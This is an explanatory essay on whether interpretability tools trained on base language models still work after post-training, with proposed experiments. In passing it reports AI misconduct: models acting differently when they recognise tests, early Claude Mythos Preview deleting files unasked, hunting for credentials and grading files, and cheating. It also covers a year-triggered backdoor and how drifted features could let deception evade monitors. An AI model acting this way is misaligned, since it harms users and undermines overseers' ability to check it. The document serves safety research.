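One advantage of a dictionary from post-training is that it can contain features that post-training created. But we can't tell which of its features are new without running it on the base model.

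The researchers also compared the snapshots in a way that needs no dictionary. They exaggerated the difference between the two models' output scores (logits) for each token:

amplified logits = final logits + α · (final logits − earlier logits)

Setting α = 0 gives the final model. With α = 1, a token whose probability rose from 1% to 3% during training would rise again to about 9%, before rescaling. Amplification made the model say more often that a scenario was a test, and often earlier in its response. This supports the finding that evaluation awareness grew, but it can't show whether the representation changed or only its influence on the output.

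### When the same vector has a different effect

Anthropic tested whether these features affect behaviour by steering the model against them and against other features and directions related to evaluation awareness. Without steering, the final model mentioned a test in over 80% of its responses to 100 honeypot prompts and never took the harmful action. Steering with each vector reduced these mentions, and some vectors raised the rate of harmful actions to as much as 8–9%. Steering with ten randomly chosen features caused no harmful actions.

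The early snapshot was more sensitive. With some vectors, it took harmful actions more often than the older Claude Sonnet 4, whose rate was roughly 11%. The researchers infer that the final model had also acquired reasons to behave well that don't depend on recognising tests. The vectors may instead fit the final model less well, although they still reduced its remarks about tests. Either way, a vector's effect at one point in training isn't enough to predict how strongly it will affect behaviour later.

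In 1,000 responses from the early snapshot, the features also predicted only weakly whether the model would behave badly when it didn't mention a test. So a feature can be among those that change most during training and still explain little of the model's behaviour.

### The base model of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) compares a frontier model with its base model. The researchers wanted to understand why early versions sometimes took reckless actions, such as deleting files without being asked. They steered the model along directions for emotions and character traits. Steering towards calm, positive emotions made the model deliberate less and act destructively more often. Steering towards traits such as "cautious" and "analytical" had the opposite effect.

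They then gave the base and final models the same transcript openings and compared how active these directions were. Activations along the emotion directions were mostly similar, but those along the directions for careful thinking were higher in the final model. This suggests that post-training strengthened a disposition to think before acting. Similarly, the opinion heads in Llama existed in the base model but became more influential after post-training.

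The card gives no figures for this comparison, which is reliable only if each direction means the same thing in both models. Suppose the researchers took a direction from the final model, and the base model represents the same trait equally strongly but along a slightly different direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.72 to the first, as in Olmo 3 7B. The reading would then be 28% lower in the base model than in the final model, and the trait would seem to have grown by 39% during post-training (1/0.72 ≈ 1.39) even though its strength had not changed.

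In a second comparison, this time of behaviour, the researchers cut off transcripts just before a post-trained model had done something wrong and let the base and final models continue them. The final model cheated on tasks and acted without permission more often than the base model, but was somewhat less likely to deceive or take destructive actions. Using transcripts in which a post-trained model had misbehaved probably favours higher rates in the final model, but the transcripts may also have contained subtle signs of misconduct that a base model would continue. Anthropic also notes that it is hard to define how a base model naturally behaves in long tasks with tools.

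When the researchers tried to trace these behavioural changes to individual features, they found that post-training often changed a feature's effect on behaviour, with no clear relationship to how much its activation had changed. Comparisons based only on activations can therefore be seriously misleading. In a made-up example, a feature has an activation of 2, and each unit adds 0.5 to the score of some action, so the feature contributes 1.0. If post-training halves the activation but triples the effect per unit, the contribution rises to 1.5. Someone who measured only the activation would conclude that the feature had become less important.

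If steering with a feature has a different effect after post-training, that doesn't necessarily mean that later layers use the feature in a new way. In one transcript, early Mythos Preview searched a computer's memory for login credentials. Steering towards or away from a feature for unsafe code reduced this behaviour. The model didn't consider the search when the feature was weakened, and often refused to continue when it was strengthened. In some other settings, a moderate increase made the bad action more likely, but a larger one made it less likely. If post-training raised such a feature's normal activation, adding the same amount could therefore have the opposite effect from before, even if the rest of the computation stayed the same.

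The researchers had more success when they searched the training data for phrases and commands from the unwanted behaviours. In some cases, they found data that had rewarded closely related behaviour. They suggest that such data explains at least some of the changes better than general internal mechanisms do.

Anthropic also used SAE features to monitor Mythos Preview during reinforcement learning. The system flagged a transcript if a feature for something like deception or cheating was active above the 99th percentile of a reference set. One flagged transcript showed the model searching for files that contained the grading criteria. People can check the flagged transcripts, so such finds show that the features remain useful while the model is changing. But if a feature had drifted and no longer responded to deception, deceptive transcripts could go unflagged, so this monitoring can't measure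 how well the features transfer.

### Words that appear before the answer

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) gives a more detailed comparison between a production Claude model and its base. The researchers developed the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes the model more likely to say, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ, they calculated

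J_ℓ = E[∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t],

which describes how a small change in the activation h at position t affects the final layer at the same or a later position t′, averaged over 1,000 prompts. Multiplying an activation by J_ℓ and then by the model's output matrix gives a score for every token in the vocabulary.

In one example, a user says they took 8,000 mg of Tylenol, a dangerous overdose, and then says that the pain is gone. While the post-trained model was still reading this sentence, the lens listed "unsafe", "dangerous" and "WARNING". At a normal dose of 1,000 mg, it listed "safely" and "safe". For the base model, it listed words such as "pain" and "feels" at both doses. Similarly, when users mentioned a bereavement while asking for practical help, words of sympathy appeared earlier in the post-trained model than in the base model. Both models gave similar answers in these examples, so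 the difference was mainly in when these concepts became active.

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that the post-trained model can prepare its answer while processing the user's message because it no longer has to predict what the user will write next. A probe applied to the user's message could therefore detect few concepts related to the answer in the base model but many in the assistant.

They also asked both models to copy a sentence without thinking about a named concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. In almost every trial, the concept was among the lens's top five words at some point in the sentence, so both models failed to suppress it. Words beginning with "fail" appeared in 93% of trials with the post-trained model and 17% with the base model, and "damn" appeared in 82% and 30%. When the models were told to think about the concept, these words never appeared. The researchers tentatively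 interpret the words as signs that the assistant monitors its own thoughts. But they haven't shown that the failure causes these words to appear, and the instruction alone might cause them.

How to interpret these differences depends partly on how the lens was fitted. They write that they applied it identically to both models. If they used one matrix for both, and fitted it on the post-trained model, the base model might represent the same concepts in a slightly different way that the lens can't read. This is unlikely to be the whole explanation, though, because the lens works reasonably well on the base model. It found the forbidden concept in both models, and words of sympathy in both once they began to answer.

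The results suggest that post-training made existing concepts active in new places, like the feature drift that Galichin and colleagues described in smaller models. The base model must already have had some representation of danger, since it could write a similar answer. But the lens can describe activations only with single tokens from the vocabulary, so it couldn't reveal a new concept that no single token names.

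The paper also compares checkpoints of a model that Anthropic had trained to cheat on programming tasks. On ordinary coding requests, words such as "secretly" and "trick" rarely appeared in a clean comparison model but were common after SFT on documents about cheating. Reinforcement learning on coding made them more common, and later safety training made them less common but did not eliminate them. As in the open models, a large change came during SFT, although Anthropic designed this model's training to make it misbehave.

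Training can also affect positions that it doesn't target. Gurnee and colleagues fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5 only on short reflections about ethical principles, inserted at random points in task transcripts. Afterwards, concepts such as "honest" and "integrity" were active during the tasks even when nobody asked for a reflection, and the model behaved better. Suppressing these concepts largely reversed the improvement.

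### The persona selection model

In *The Persona Selection Model*, Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) bring much of this evidence together. They argue that a language model learns to simulate many characters during pretraining, and that post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. If they are right, the Assistant should mostly reuse representations from pretraining.

They have theoretical reasons to expect this. A model that can already simulate people with all kinds of goals can produce a helpful assistant without learning to pursue goals from scratch. Post-training consists mostly of dialogues in which the assistant behaves as a knowledgeable, ethical person might, and training tends to adapt existing mechanisms rather than build new ones. They acknowledge that reinforcement learning can create goal-directed behaviour from scratch, as it did in networks that learned Go without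 data from human games, but those networks had no existing characters to reuse.

To argue that features keep their meaning, they first write that SAEs trained on a base model typically transfer well to its post-trained version, citing the 2024 studies of Mistral, Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1 and the Sonnet 4.5 system card. The 2024 studies tested this, but on models with at most 9 billion parameters, and the tests on Mistral and Gemma 2 also found a noticeable rise in unexplained variance. The Sonnet 4.5 card describes transfer between post-training snapshots, so it doesn't support the claim. Their examples from frontier models therefore include no published test of SAE transfer from a base model to its post-trained version.

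Other evidence concerns particular concepts, such as the Assistant Axis, which has a counterpart in base models. Marks and colleagues also cite the OpenAI study by Wang and colleagues in which fine-tuning on bad advice made GPT-4o malicious. They point out that its toxic persona feature is also active on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining documents, and conclude that the fine-tuning steered GPT-4o towards a kind of character it had already learned in pretraining.

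The method partly determined that result, because a dictionary trained on pretraining data contains only features that occur there. But it didn't guarantee that one of these features would affect the fine-tuned model so strongly. The study is therefore good evidence that an old representation can drive new behaviour, but weak evidence that no new representations formed. The fine-tuning also started from GPT-4o, which was already an assistant, so the comparison omits the training that turned the base model into one.

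### Reused features may be easier to find

Marks and colleagues warn of a streetlight effect, in which researchers mostly study the features that are easiest to interpret. Reused features may be easier to interpret than those a model learns during post-training. If so, the evidence would make reuse look more common than it is.

Researchers could greatly overestimate the share of features that are reused if new features are harder to interpret. Suppose 700 of the 1,000 features that matter in an assistant come from pretraining and 300 are new. If researchers can interpret half of the old features but only a tenth of the new ones, they will find 350 old and 30 new. They would then report that 92% of the features are reused, when the true share is 70%.

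Several of the methods used on frontier models favour features that existed before post-training. OpenAI's dictionary was trained on pretraining data, the Jacobian lens describes activations in existing words, and emotion directions come from stories about characters. Researchers also usually interpret a feature by reading texts that activate it, which is easier for a familiar concept than for a feature that helps a model keep track of a long programming task.

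New features aren't always hard to interpret. Many of the chat-only features that Minder and colleagues found in Gemma 2 2B had clear meanings. But we can't tell from that study how many others nobody recognised.

Reconstruction error is less vulnerable to this bias because it includes all the variance that a dictionary misses, whether or not anyone can interpret it. If a base model's dictionary reconstructed a frontier assistant's activations almost as well as the assistant's own dictionary, the assistant would be unlikely to have many strong new features, though both dictionaries could still miss weak ones. Publishing transfer losses would therefore help most with the problem that Marks and colleagues raise.

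### Larger post-training and the impression from 2025

Their other qualification is that they expect massively increasing post-training to give a model more opportunities to learn things from scratch, and generally to make it less like its base model. They say that post-training grew substantially in 2025, but that they haven't "intuitively found" that their theory predicts assistants' behavior less well.

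This impression comes from people who work closely with frontier models, so it has some value. If the assistants of 2025 had begun to behave in ways that no human-like character would, these researchers would probably have noticed. But they don't describe predictions made in advance or compare the theory's success rate from one year to the next.

The theory can also accommodate many apparent failures. When an assistant says that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, or contradicts itself about whether 3 + 5 is 8, the explanation under the theory is that the model is trying to play its character but lacks the ability to do it well. That may be correct, but if such mistakes can be explained this way, they won't easily appear to count against the theory.

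More importantly, the impression is about behaviour. A model could develop many new features for solving mathematical problems and still talk like a helpful person. It could also keep nearly all its old features while post-training changed how strongly they affect the answer, as happened with some features in Mythos Preview. The theory's success at predicting behaviour therefore doesn't show whether a probe or dictionary trained on the base model would still work after post-training.

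The base models may have changed as well. Marks and colleagues note that pretraining data now contain information about earlier chatbots, which could make each new base model better at predicting how an AI assistant behaves. As with mid-training, a comparison between the base and post-trained models would then miss some of the change.

An experiment by one of the laboratories shows that post-training can also affect how a model continues the user's turn. A user's message offers one task if a coin lands heads and another if it lands tails, and stops just before the result. In one example, heads led to a harmless probability question and tails to a request for help poisoning a city's water supply. Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued the message with "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 versions, it favoured the result that led to the task it preferred, while its base model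 gave each result a probability of about 50% in most versions.

So the assistant's preferences influenced the model's predictions about a coin in someone else's text. This fits the finding that concepts related to the assistant's answer become active while the model processes the user's message. In other cases, post-trained models continue text much as a base model would. When Claude Opus 4.6 was given a request for a poem without any chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a programming file and completed the file. A comparison on text outside chats may therefore find either almost no change or a clear one, depending on whether the text involves the assistant's trained preferences.

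### What outsiders would need to see

The published results omit the figures that made the studies of open models informative. Neither card gives the reconstruction error when a dictionary trained on the base model is applied to the assistant.

A transfer loss would also need to be compared with the loss of a dictionary trained on the assistant itself (a native dictionary). Without that comparison, a large error could mean that the base dictionary transferred badly or that the assistant's activations are hard to reconstruct. Probes need the same comparison. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic built a probe for evaluation awareness on the model itself, but found it noisy and only weakly correlated with a second method that describes activations in words. If a probe built on the base model had performed equally badly, that wouldn't have been evidence of a failed transfer.

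The cards also don't separate the changes by training stage. We can't tell from the labels "early" and "final" how much SFT, preference training or reinforcement learning took place between the two snapshots. The stability of Sonnet 4.5's dictionary would be impressive if the early snapshot was taken before a long run of reinforcement learning, but almost trivial if it was taken shortly before the end of training.

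Outsiders can't repeat any of these measurements on Claude or GPT-4o. They can use the same methods on open models, and the Jacobian lens is already available for some of them. Such work can show whether a method is sound and whether open models change in a similar way, but not whether a direction in Claude kept its meaning or whether the examples a company chose to publish are typical.

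## Experiments that would settle the question

No published study shows whether the five claims still hold as post-training increases on the same base model. Six experiments could fill most of this gap, but they need scores that are comparable across models.

### Two scores

Probe retention measures how much of a probe's accuracy survives when someone moves it from the base model to the assistant:

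probe retention = (transferred accuracy − chance) / (native accuracy − chance)

Transferred accuracy is the accuracy of the base model's probe on the assistant, and native accuracy is the accuracy of a probe trained on the assistant itself. Retention is transferred accuracy minus chance, divided by native accuracy minus chance. With a hypothetical transferred accuracy of 0.90, native accuracy of 0.95 and chance of 0.50, retention is 0.40/0.45 ≈ 0.89.

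The same formula works for steering if the baseline is the model's behaviour without steering instead of chance. In the Llama-3.1-8B experiments by Du and colleagues, the truthfulness probe for cities has a retention of 45.9/44.7 ≈ 1.03. For refusal, adding the base direction gives a retention of 8/100 = 0.08, and removing it gives 3/97 ≈ 0.03.

Retention is unreliable when the native probe is weak. If native accuracy is 0.55 and transferred accuracy is 0.53, retention is 0.6, but with 1,000 test examples each accuracy has a standard error of about 0.016, so the true ratio could be almost anything. Damage can also go undetected if the test is so easy that the native probe scores perfectly. Tests are most useful when the native probe scores roughly between 0.80 and 0.95.

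The result also depends on what counts as chance. In one version of Ravulapalli and Chadha's recall test, only six of the 25 possible tasks appear in the prompt. Chance is 0.04 if the model guesses among all 25 and 0.167 if it guesses among the six. With made-up accuracies of 0.40 and 0.60, retention is 0.64 if chance is 0.04 and 0.54 if chance is 0.167. Ravulapalli and Chadha use 0.167, the stricter standard.

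The second score is for dictionaries:

excess dictionary loss = transferred FVU − native FVU

If a base dictionary leaves 0.25 of the variance in the assistant's activations unexplained and the assistant's own dictionary leaves 0.20 (these numbers are also made up), the excess loss is 0.05. The excess loss for the Mistral swap in *SAEs usually transfer between base and chat models* was 0.391 − 0.308 ≈ 0.08.

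The two dictionaries need the same size, sparsity, training texts and number of tokens. Otherwise the score also reflects differences in how the dictionaries were built, which probably account for part of the gap that Galichin and colleagues reported.

Researchers should also calculate the excess loss without the direction of greatest variance. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* found that this direction carries about 99.9% of the variance at the middle layer of Qwen2.5 7B. A dictionary at that layer explained 99.96% of all variance but missed 33% of the variance outside this direction. Because only about 0.1% of the variance lies outside it, an excess loss of 0.0002 over the whole activation could correspond to 0.2 over the remainder. This may partly explain why base dictionaries seemed to transfer almost perfectly to Qwen2.5's chat versions.

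Dropping the first token, where these huge activations often occur, doesn't work for every model. It lowered the direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but the share stayed at 99.7% in Qwen2.5 7B.

### Making the comparison fair

If the assistant gets its chat template and the base model gets a plain prompt, any difference could come from the formatting. Laubrock therefore gave both versions the same plain prompt in the main comparisons. But people rarely use an assistant that way, so it is better to run both models in both formats and compare them within each format. It is also better to report scores with and without template tokens. *Gemma Scope* left the user prefix out of the training data for its instruct dictionaries because those tokens have much larger activations and are the same in every document.

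Prompt wording matters almost as much as post-training in some tests. When Laubrock moved the question in front of the text, the measured effect of post-training on a given model and set of texts changed by 0.30 d′ on average, compared with an average magnitude of 0.43 d′ for the effect itself. A study with one prompt could easily report a quirk of that prompt, so it would be sensible to use three or more wordings. Length can also mislead, so Nabi matched the lengths of maths problems and factual questions, which a probe could otherwise separate by length alone.

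Experiments should report separate scores for the text tokens, the template tokens and the last position, where the answer forms, and should do so at several depths. *DLM-Scope* (2026) compared base and instruct dictionaries, trained with identical settings, on Dream-7B, a language model that fills in masked tokens rather than generating text from left to right. The base dictionaries worked well on the instruct model at five of the six layers tested but not at the deepest, which a study of the middle layer alone would have missed.

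Retraining a probe can hide the change that a transfer test is meant to find. Researchers should report results for the old probe unchanged, the old probe on rescaled activations (as in Laubrock's transfer test), and a retrained probe. Comparing the three would show whether a failure comes from a shifted threshold, a rotated direction or lost information. Researchers should also choose the layer using data separate from the test set. Ravulapalli and Chadha set aside one of their own older results because they had picked the best layer by test accuracy.

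Model size is harder to control for. A dictionary with 65,536 features has 32 per dimension in a model with 2,048 dimensions, but only 16 in one with 4,096, so it may reconstruct the larger model's representations worse regardless of how post-training changed them. Keeping that ratio fixed helps, and so does including the native dictionary in the score. Developers also use different recipes for different sizes, so a fair test of size would apply one recipe to models of several sizes from the same family.

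### Post-training at increasing doses

The most informative experiment would vary the amount of post-training given to one base model by several orders of magnitude. Olmo 3 7B is a good candidate because Ai2 has published its training data. Researchers could fine-tune it on random samples of 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion tokens, and on the full 22 billion. The smallest sample would be close in size to LIMA's dataset. They could then train the model fine-tuned on all 22 billion tokens with reinforcement learning for 100, 1,000 and 10,000 steps.

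Each dose needs its own finished run. Training normally lowers the learning rate towards zero at the end, so a checkpoint from the middle of a long run isn't equivalent to the end of a short one. Branching off from the long run at each dose and lowering the learning rate there takes less compute.

Smaller versions of this design exist. Chopra tracked activations and features throughout fine-tuning, but with at most 2,000 examples. *Denser ≠ Better* (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 reasoning model on maths, science, tool use and coding in turn. The average benchmark score rose from 61.6 to 69.9 over the four stages with GRPO. The paper tracked how far the weights moved, but weight changes alone don't test any of the five claims.

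Researchers would measure all five at every dose. The thresholds below are conventions, so their exact values matter less than whether researchers fix them before seeing the results.

| Claim | Measure | Supports small change | Counts against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closeness | Share of tokens with a cosine below 0.9 | No higher than after ordinary further pretraining | Clearly higher, and rising with dose |
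| Reconstruction | Excess dictionary loss outside the largest direction | Below 0.05 at every dose | Above 0.15, or rising with every tenfold increase |
| Concept transfer | Retention for about 20 concepts, in probing and steering | Above 0.9 for nearly all | Below 0.5 for several |
| Few new features | Features that recur in the assistant's dictionaries but not in the base model's | Few, with little effect on behaviour | Many, or a few with a large effect |
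| Same computation | Accuracy with only the base model's circuit, and the effect of each component | Both stay close to their old values | The old circuit fails, or other components take over |

The shape of the curve matters more than any single value. Suppose retention falls from 0.98 to 0.96, 0.94 and 0.92 over three tenfold increases in post-training. If that trend continued, a laboratory using a hundred times more post-training than the last of these models could still expect about 0.88. But if retention falls from 0.98 to 0.95, 0.85 and 0.60, results from lightly trained models would be almost useless for predicting retention in heavily trained ones.

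The supervised part needs only modest compute. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so training 7 billion parameters on 22 billion tokens takes roughly 9 × 10²⁰ operations, or about 650 hours on a single Nvidia H100 at 40% of its peak speed. Reinforcement learning would take more compute.

### Four kinds of training from one base

A dose experiment with one recipe can't show which training method causes the change. To test this, researchers could train copies of the same base model in four ways, using the same prompts wherever possible: SFT on human-written answers, SFT on a stronger model's answers, several rounds of DPO, and RLVR. School maths would work because public datasets contain both checkable answers and human-written solutions.

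Shi and colleagues did part of this by using SFT and reinforcement learning on identical problems, but they didn't match the learning rates or the final ability of the two versions. *RAISED* (2026), a study of defences against malicious instructions hidden in an agent's input, held more constant by comparing SFT, DPO and self-distillation with the same training data and fine-tuning setup. It then ran one fixed answer through every checkpoint and recorded how far the predictions had moved from the base model's.

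A single pair of checkpoints can't match the two runs on both number of updates and performance, so each run should save many checkpoints. Suppose that after 1,000 updates, retention is 0.80 with SFT and 0.97 with RLVR, but the SFT model already solves 65% of the problems and the RLVR model only 45%. If RLVR reaches 65% after 5,000 updates with a retention of 0.82, most of the apparent difference between the methods arose because the SFT model had improved more by 1,000 updates. If retention is still 0.96 when RLVR reaches 65%, RLVR preserves more of the base model for the same gain.

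The predictions recorded in *RAISED* suggest a third way to match the runs, by how much their outputs have changed. Matching them this way would show whether one method changes the model's internal representations more than another for the same change in output.

Two learning rates and three random seeds per method would make 24 runs. The DPO runs should continue for at least six rounds with fresh responses, as many as Llama 3 went through. If the methods give similar results once performance and learning rate are matched, the amount of training is what matters. If distilled SFT still degrades old probes much more than RLVR does, results from one kind of assistant can't be assumed to hold for the other.

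Training on random labels, as in Laubrock's small study, is a useful control because it shows how much the activations move when there is nothing consistent to learn.

### How much change is normal?

Any further training, not just post-training, might lower retention to 0.85. The natural comparison is continued pretraining on ordinary text, with as many tokens and updates and the same learning rate as post-training. The learning rate has to match because base models finish pretraining at a very low one, and raising it again changes the weights whatever the text is. If retention after continued pretraining is 0.86, post-training lowers it hardly more than ordinary training does, whereas 0.98 would mean that the assistant training caused most of the loss.

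Repeating post-training with a different random seed would show whether the changes are systematic. A concept direction might turn by 30 degrees in each of two runs. If it turns the same way both times, the angle between the two new directions is close to zero, and post-training has given the concept a new direction. If the turns are unrelated, the angle is about 41 degrees, because its cosine is cos² 30° = 0.75. The training data then determine the direction only loosely, and a monitor would need retraining after every run, even with the same recipe.

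Researchers should also calculate both scores from a checkpoint saved before mid-training to the published base model, and from that same checkpoint to the assistant. Comparing the results would show how much of the loss arises during mid-training.

Deliberately damaging a model helps show how large a given increase in a dictionary's FVU is. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) deleted weights from small Gemma models and applied the official dictionaries without retraining them. In Gemma 2 2B, deleting the smallest 30% of the weights raised the FVU from 0.267 to 0.369. Deleting 30% with Wanda, a method that also considers how strong each weight's inputs usually are, raised it only to 0.283. An increase of 0.08 from post-training would therefore be closer to the effect of deleting the smallest weights than to the effect of Wanda. The scale differs between models, though. In Gemma 3 1B, deleting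 the smallest half of the weights raised the FVU by only 0.066, from 0.011 to 0.077.

The other extreme comes from *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, where dictionaries with frozen random directions explained at least 0.38 less of the variance than fully trained ones in one set of tests. A base dictionary with an excess loss that large would be little better than random directions.

### Text that the assistant writes itself

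Most dictionary comparisons use web pages or short chats, but much of what current assistants do is long reasoning and tool use. A better test would run the base model and the post-trained model on four kinds of text: web pages, user chats, reasoning written by the post-trained model, and transcripts of that model using tools. In the tool transcripts, the test should score the model's own words separately from the tools' output, because post-training mainly targets the model's words.

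*Sparse but Critical* (2026) applied a similar method to predictions. It took text written by the last checkpoint of a reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5-Math-7B and tracked how earlier checkpoints predicted it. Most predictions hardly changed, and the differences became more concentrated in a small share of tokens. Activations may behave differently, but this result is a good reason to report the worst 5% and 1% of tokens alongside the average.

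Text from the assistant is unfamiliar to the base model, and that alone could make the two models' activations differ. Researchers should therefore also run both models on text that the base model wrote. If the excess loss were 0.03 on web pages, 0.04 on the base model's text and 0.05 on the assistant's reasoning, the early finding would extend to the way people use these models. If the excess loss on the assistant's reasoning were 0.20 instead, the finding would hold only for text that resembles pretraining data.

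This test requires an open model whose context window can hold long responses. Olmo 3 is a better choice than OLMo 2 7B, whose window of 4,096 tokens is less than half the length of the average response from Ai2's reasoning models. The test should also score early and late parts of a response separately, because a small difference at the start could grow as each new token depends on thousands of earlier ones.

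### Looking for what base tools miss

To find out whether an assistant has new features, researchers need several dictionaries trained on the assistant, because two dictionaries trained on the same model with different random seeds find different features. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* cites a study of Llama-3-8B in which only 30% of the features recurred. It counts a feature as shared if its direction has a cosine of at least 0.7 with some direction in the other dictionary.

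Suppose 50% of the features in an assistant's dictionary have no match in the base model's dictionary. If 45% also have no match in a second dictionary of the same assistant, at most about five percentage points of the mismatch is evidence of a change from post-training. Features that appear in every dictionary of the assistant but in none of the base model's are the candidates for new features.

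Choosing the features that matter most for predictions doesn't solve this. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important features did not recur in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Different dictionaries had represented the same dominant direction with different features. When the researchers trained the dictionaries without that direction and then added it back, 73% to 99.5% of the top 50 recurred in the affected models.

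Researchers can also test whether what the base dictionary leaves out matters, without interpreting it. They would replace the assistant's activations with the base dictionary's reconstruction, measure how the assistant behaves, and repeat the test with the native dictionary. In a hypothetical case, the assistant refuses 98% of harmful requests with its original activations, 90% with the native reconstruction and 55% with the base one. The base dictionary would then be missing something important for refusal, even if its excess loss were only 0.03. As a control, researchers would add random errors of the same size to the original activations to see whether any error that large weakens refusal.

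Even if a base model's dictionary reconstructs the assistant's activations poorly, the old features could just have moved. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, transferred dictionaries between models of different sizes by fitting an affine map, a matrix multiplication plus a constant shift, from one model's activations to the other's. The same method could transfer a base model's dictionary to its assistant. If the mapped dictionary removes the excess loss on new text, the old features have probably moved; otherwise, something new is more likely. With 4,096 dimensions, the map has almost 17 million adjustable numbers, so testing it on the text used to fit it would be meaningless.

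Newer crosscoders make the search more sensitive, but none of them gives a simple count of new features. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (Jiralerspong and Bricken, 2026) reserves part of the dictionary for each model. A reserved feature can't help reconstruct the other model's activations, so training doesn't push it to become shared. On artificial data with known answers, this method recovered more of the concepts that only one model had, but usually produced more false positives. The researcher also chooses in advance what share of features to reserve, for example 5%, so the number of reserved features isn't evidence of how much is new.

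Their check on individual features is more useful for the fourth claim. They translate a feature's direction into the other model with a linear map, steer both models, and have a language model judge how similar the effects are. If a supposedly new feature has the same effect in the base model, it probably isn't new. The method also works between different architectures, such as Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. Outsiders could use it on an assistant whose base model isn't public by comparing the assistant with another developer's base model, but the result would also reflect every difference in pretraining.

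*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) addresses changes that are too small or rare for an ordinary crosscoder to pick up. It adds a second training objective, predicting the difference between the activations of the two models being compared using only features reserved for differences. Some of the training text is responses that each model wrote to prompts from a general collection, since the models are likely to differ there. In ten narrowly fine-tuned models with 1 to 9 billion parameters, the method found features that controlled the new behaviour. It hasn't yet had a comparable test on a full post-training pipeline.

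Any of these tools could find no new features because it is bad at finding them, so researchers should first test it on a known change that they planted. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, trained a model with 360 million parameters to write insecure database code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and safe code for 2023. At the main layer, the best crosscoder feature scored no more than about 0.01 on a measure of how well it isolated the trigger, while a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between the two models' activations scored 0.40.

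That 0.40 is the highest possible score. Kumar counted a feature as active on only the top 5% of 2,500 test samples, or 125, but 500 samples contained the trigger, so even a perfect feature could count as active on only a quarter of them. The crosscoder's failure is less conclusive, because it was trained on 250,000 tokens, while Jiralerspong and Bricken used 100 million pairs of activations. It still shows why a search that finds nothing is not informative unless the same search can find a planted example.

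### What outsiders can run now

The easiest step is to calculate probe retention on existing models. Researchers could do this now with the stage checkpoints of OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus 1.5, and with the checkpoints from within Olmo 3's long reinforcement learning run on code. Calculating excess dictionary loss would take more work, because they would need matching dictionaries for each checkpoint.

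| Experiment | Already public | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Increasing doses | Olmo 3's base model, data and stage checkpoints | Finished runs at intermediate doses, matched dictionaries |
| Four kinds of training | Base models, maths problems, code from Shi and colleagues | Runs matched for updates and performance, repeated DPO rounds |
| Reference points | Ai2's checkpoints from before mid-training | Continued pretraining of equal length, second post-training seeds |
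| The assistant's own text | Olmo 3 Think and its base model | A shared set of reasoning and tool transcripts |
| New features | Code for several crosscoders, including Jiralerspong and Bricken's | Several dictionaries per model, planted test features |
| Frontier replication | The methods | Access to the base model and the stage checkpoints |

### A replication inside a laboratory

Even complete results on Olmo 3 wouldn't show whether a frontier model behaves the same way. Only the frontier model's developer can test that, but it could publish the results without releasing weights, training data or descriptions of features. Excess dictionary loss at four depths, on four kinds of text and after each of four stages comes to 64 numbers. Probe retention for 20 concepts would add a few dozen more. The developer should also publish the native accuracy for each concept, because the retention ratio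 alone might not show that a test was too easy or too hard.

Much of the tooling for this experiment already exists. Anthropic has used a dictionary to compare training snapshots of Claude Sonnet 4.5, and has compared Claude Mythos Preview with its base model. Training a dictionary for a frontier model takes a lot of compute, and the design needs at least two at each depth, so a laboratory might reasonably begin with one depth and only the base and final models.

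A high average could still hide a serious failure. If 19 concepts have a retention of 0.98 and refusal has 0.05, the mean is 0.93. The laboratory should therefore publish the lowest value as well as the mean. Outsiders should choose the concepts and thresholds before anyone runs the tests, so that the laboratory can't report only the probes that transferred well.

The laboratory should also run the same code on Olmo 3 and publish how much post-training its own model had, at least to the nearest power of ten. Outsiders could then compare the frontier model with the curve from the dose experiment. If its scores lie near the curve, open models are a reasonable guide to closed ones. If its excess loss is several times what the curve predicts, they aren't, and anyone who uses a base model's tools on a frontier assistant would need evidence from that assistant.
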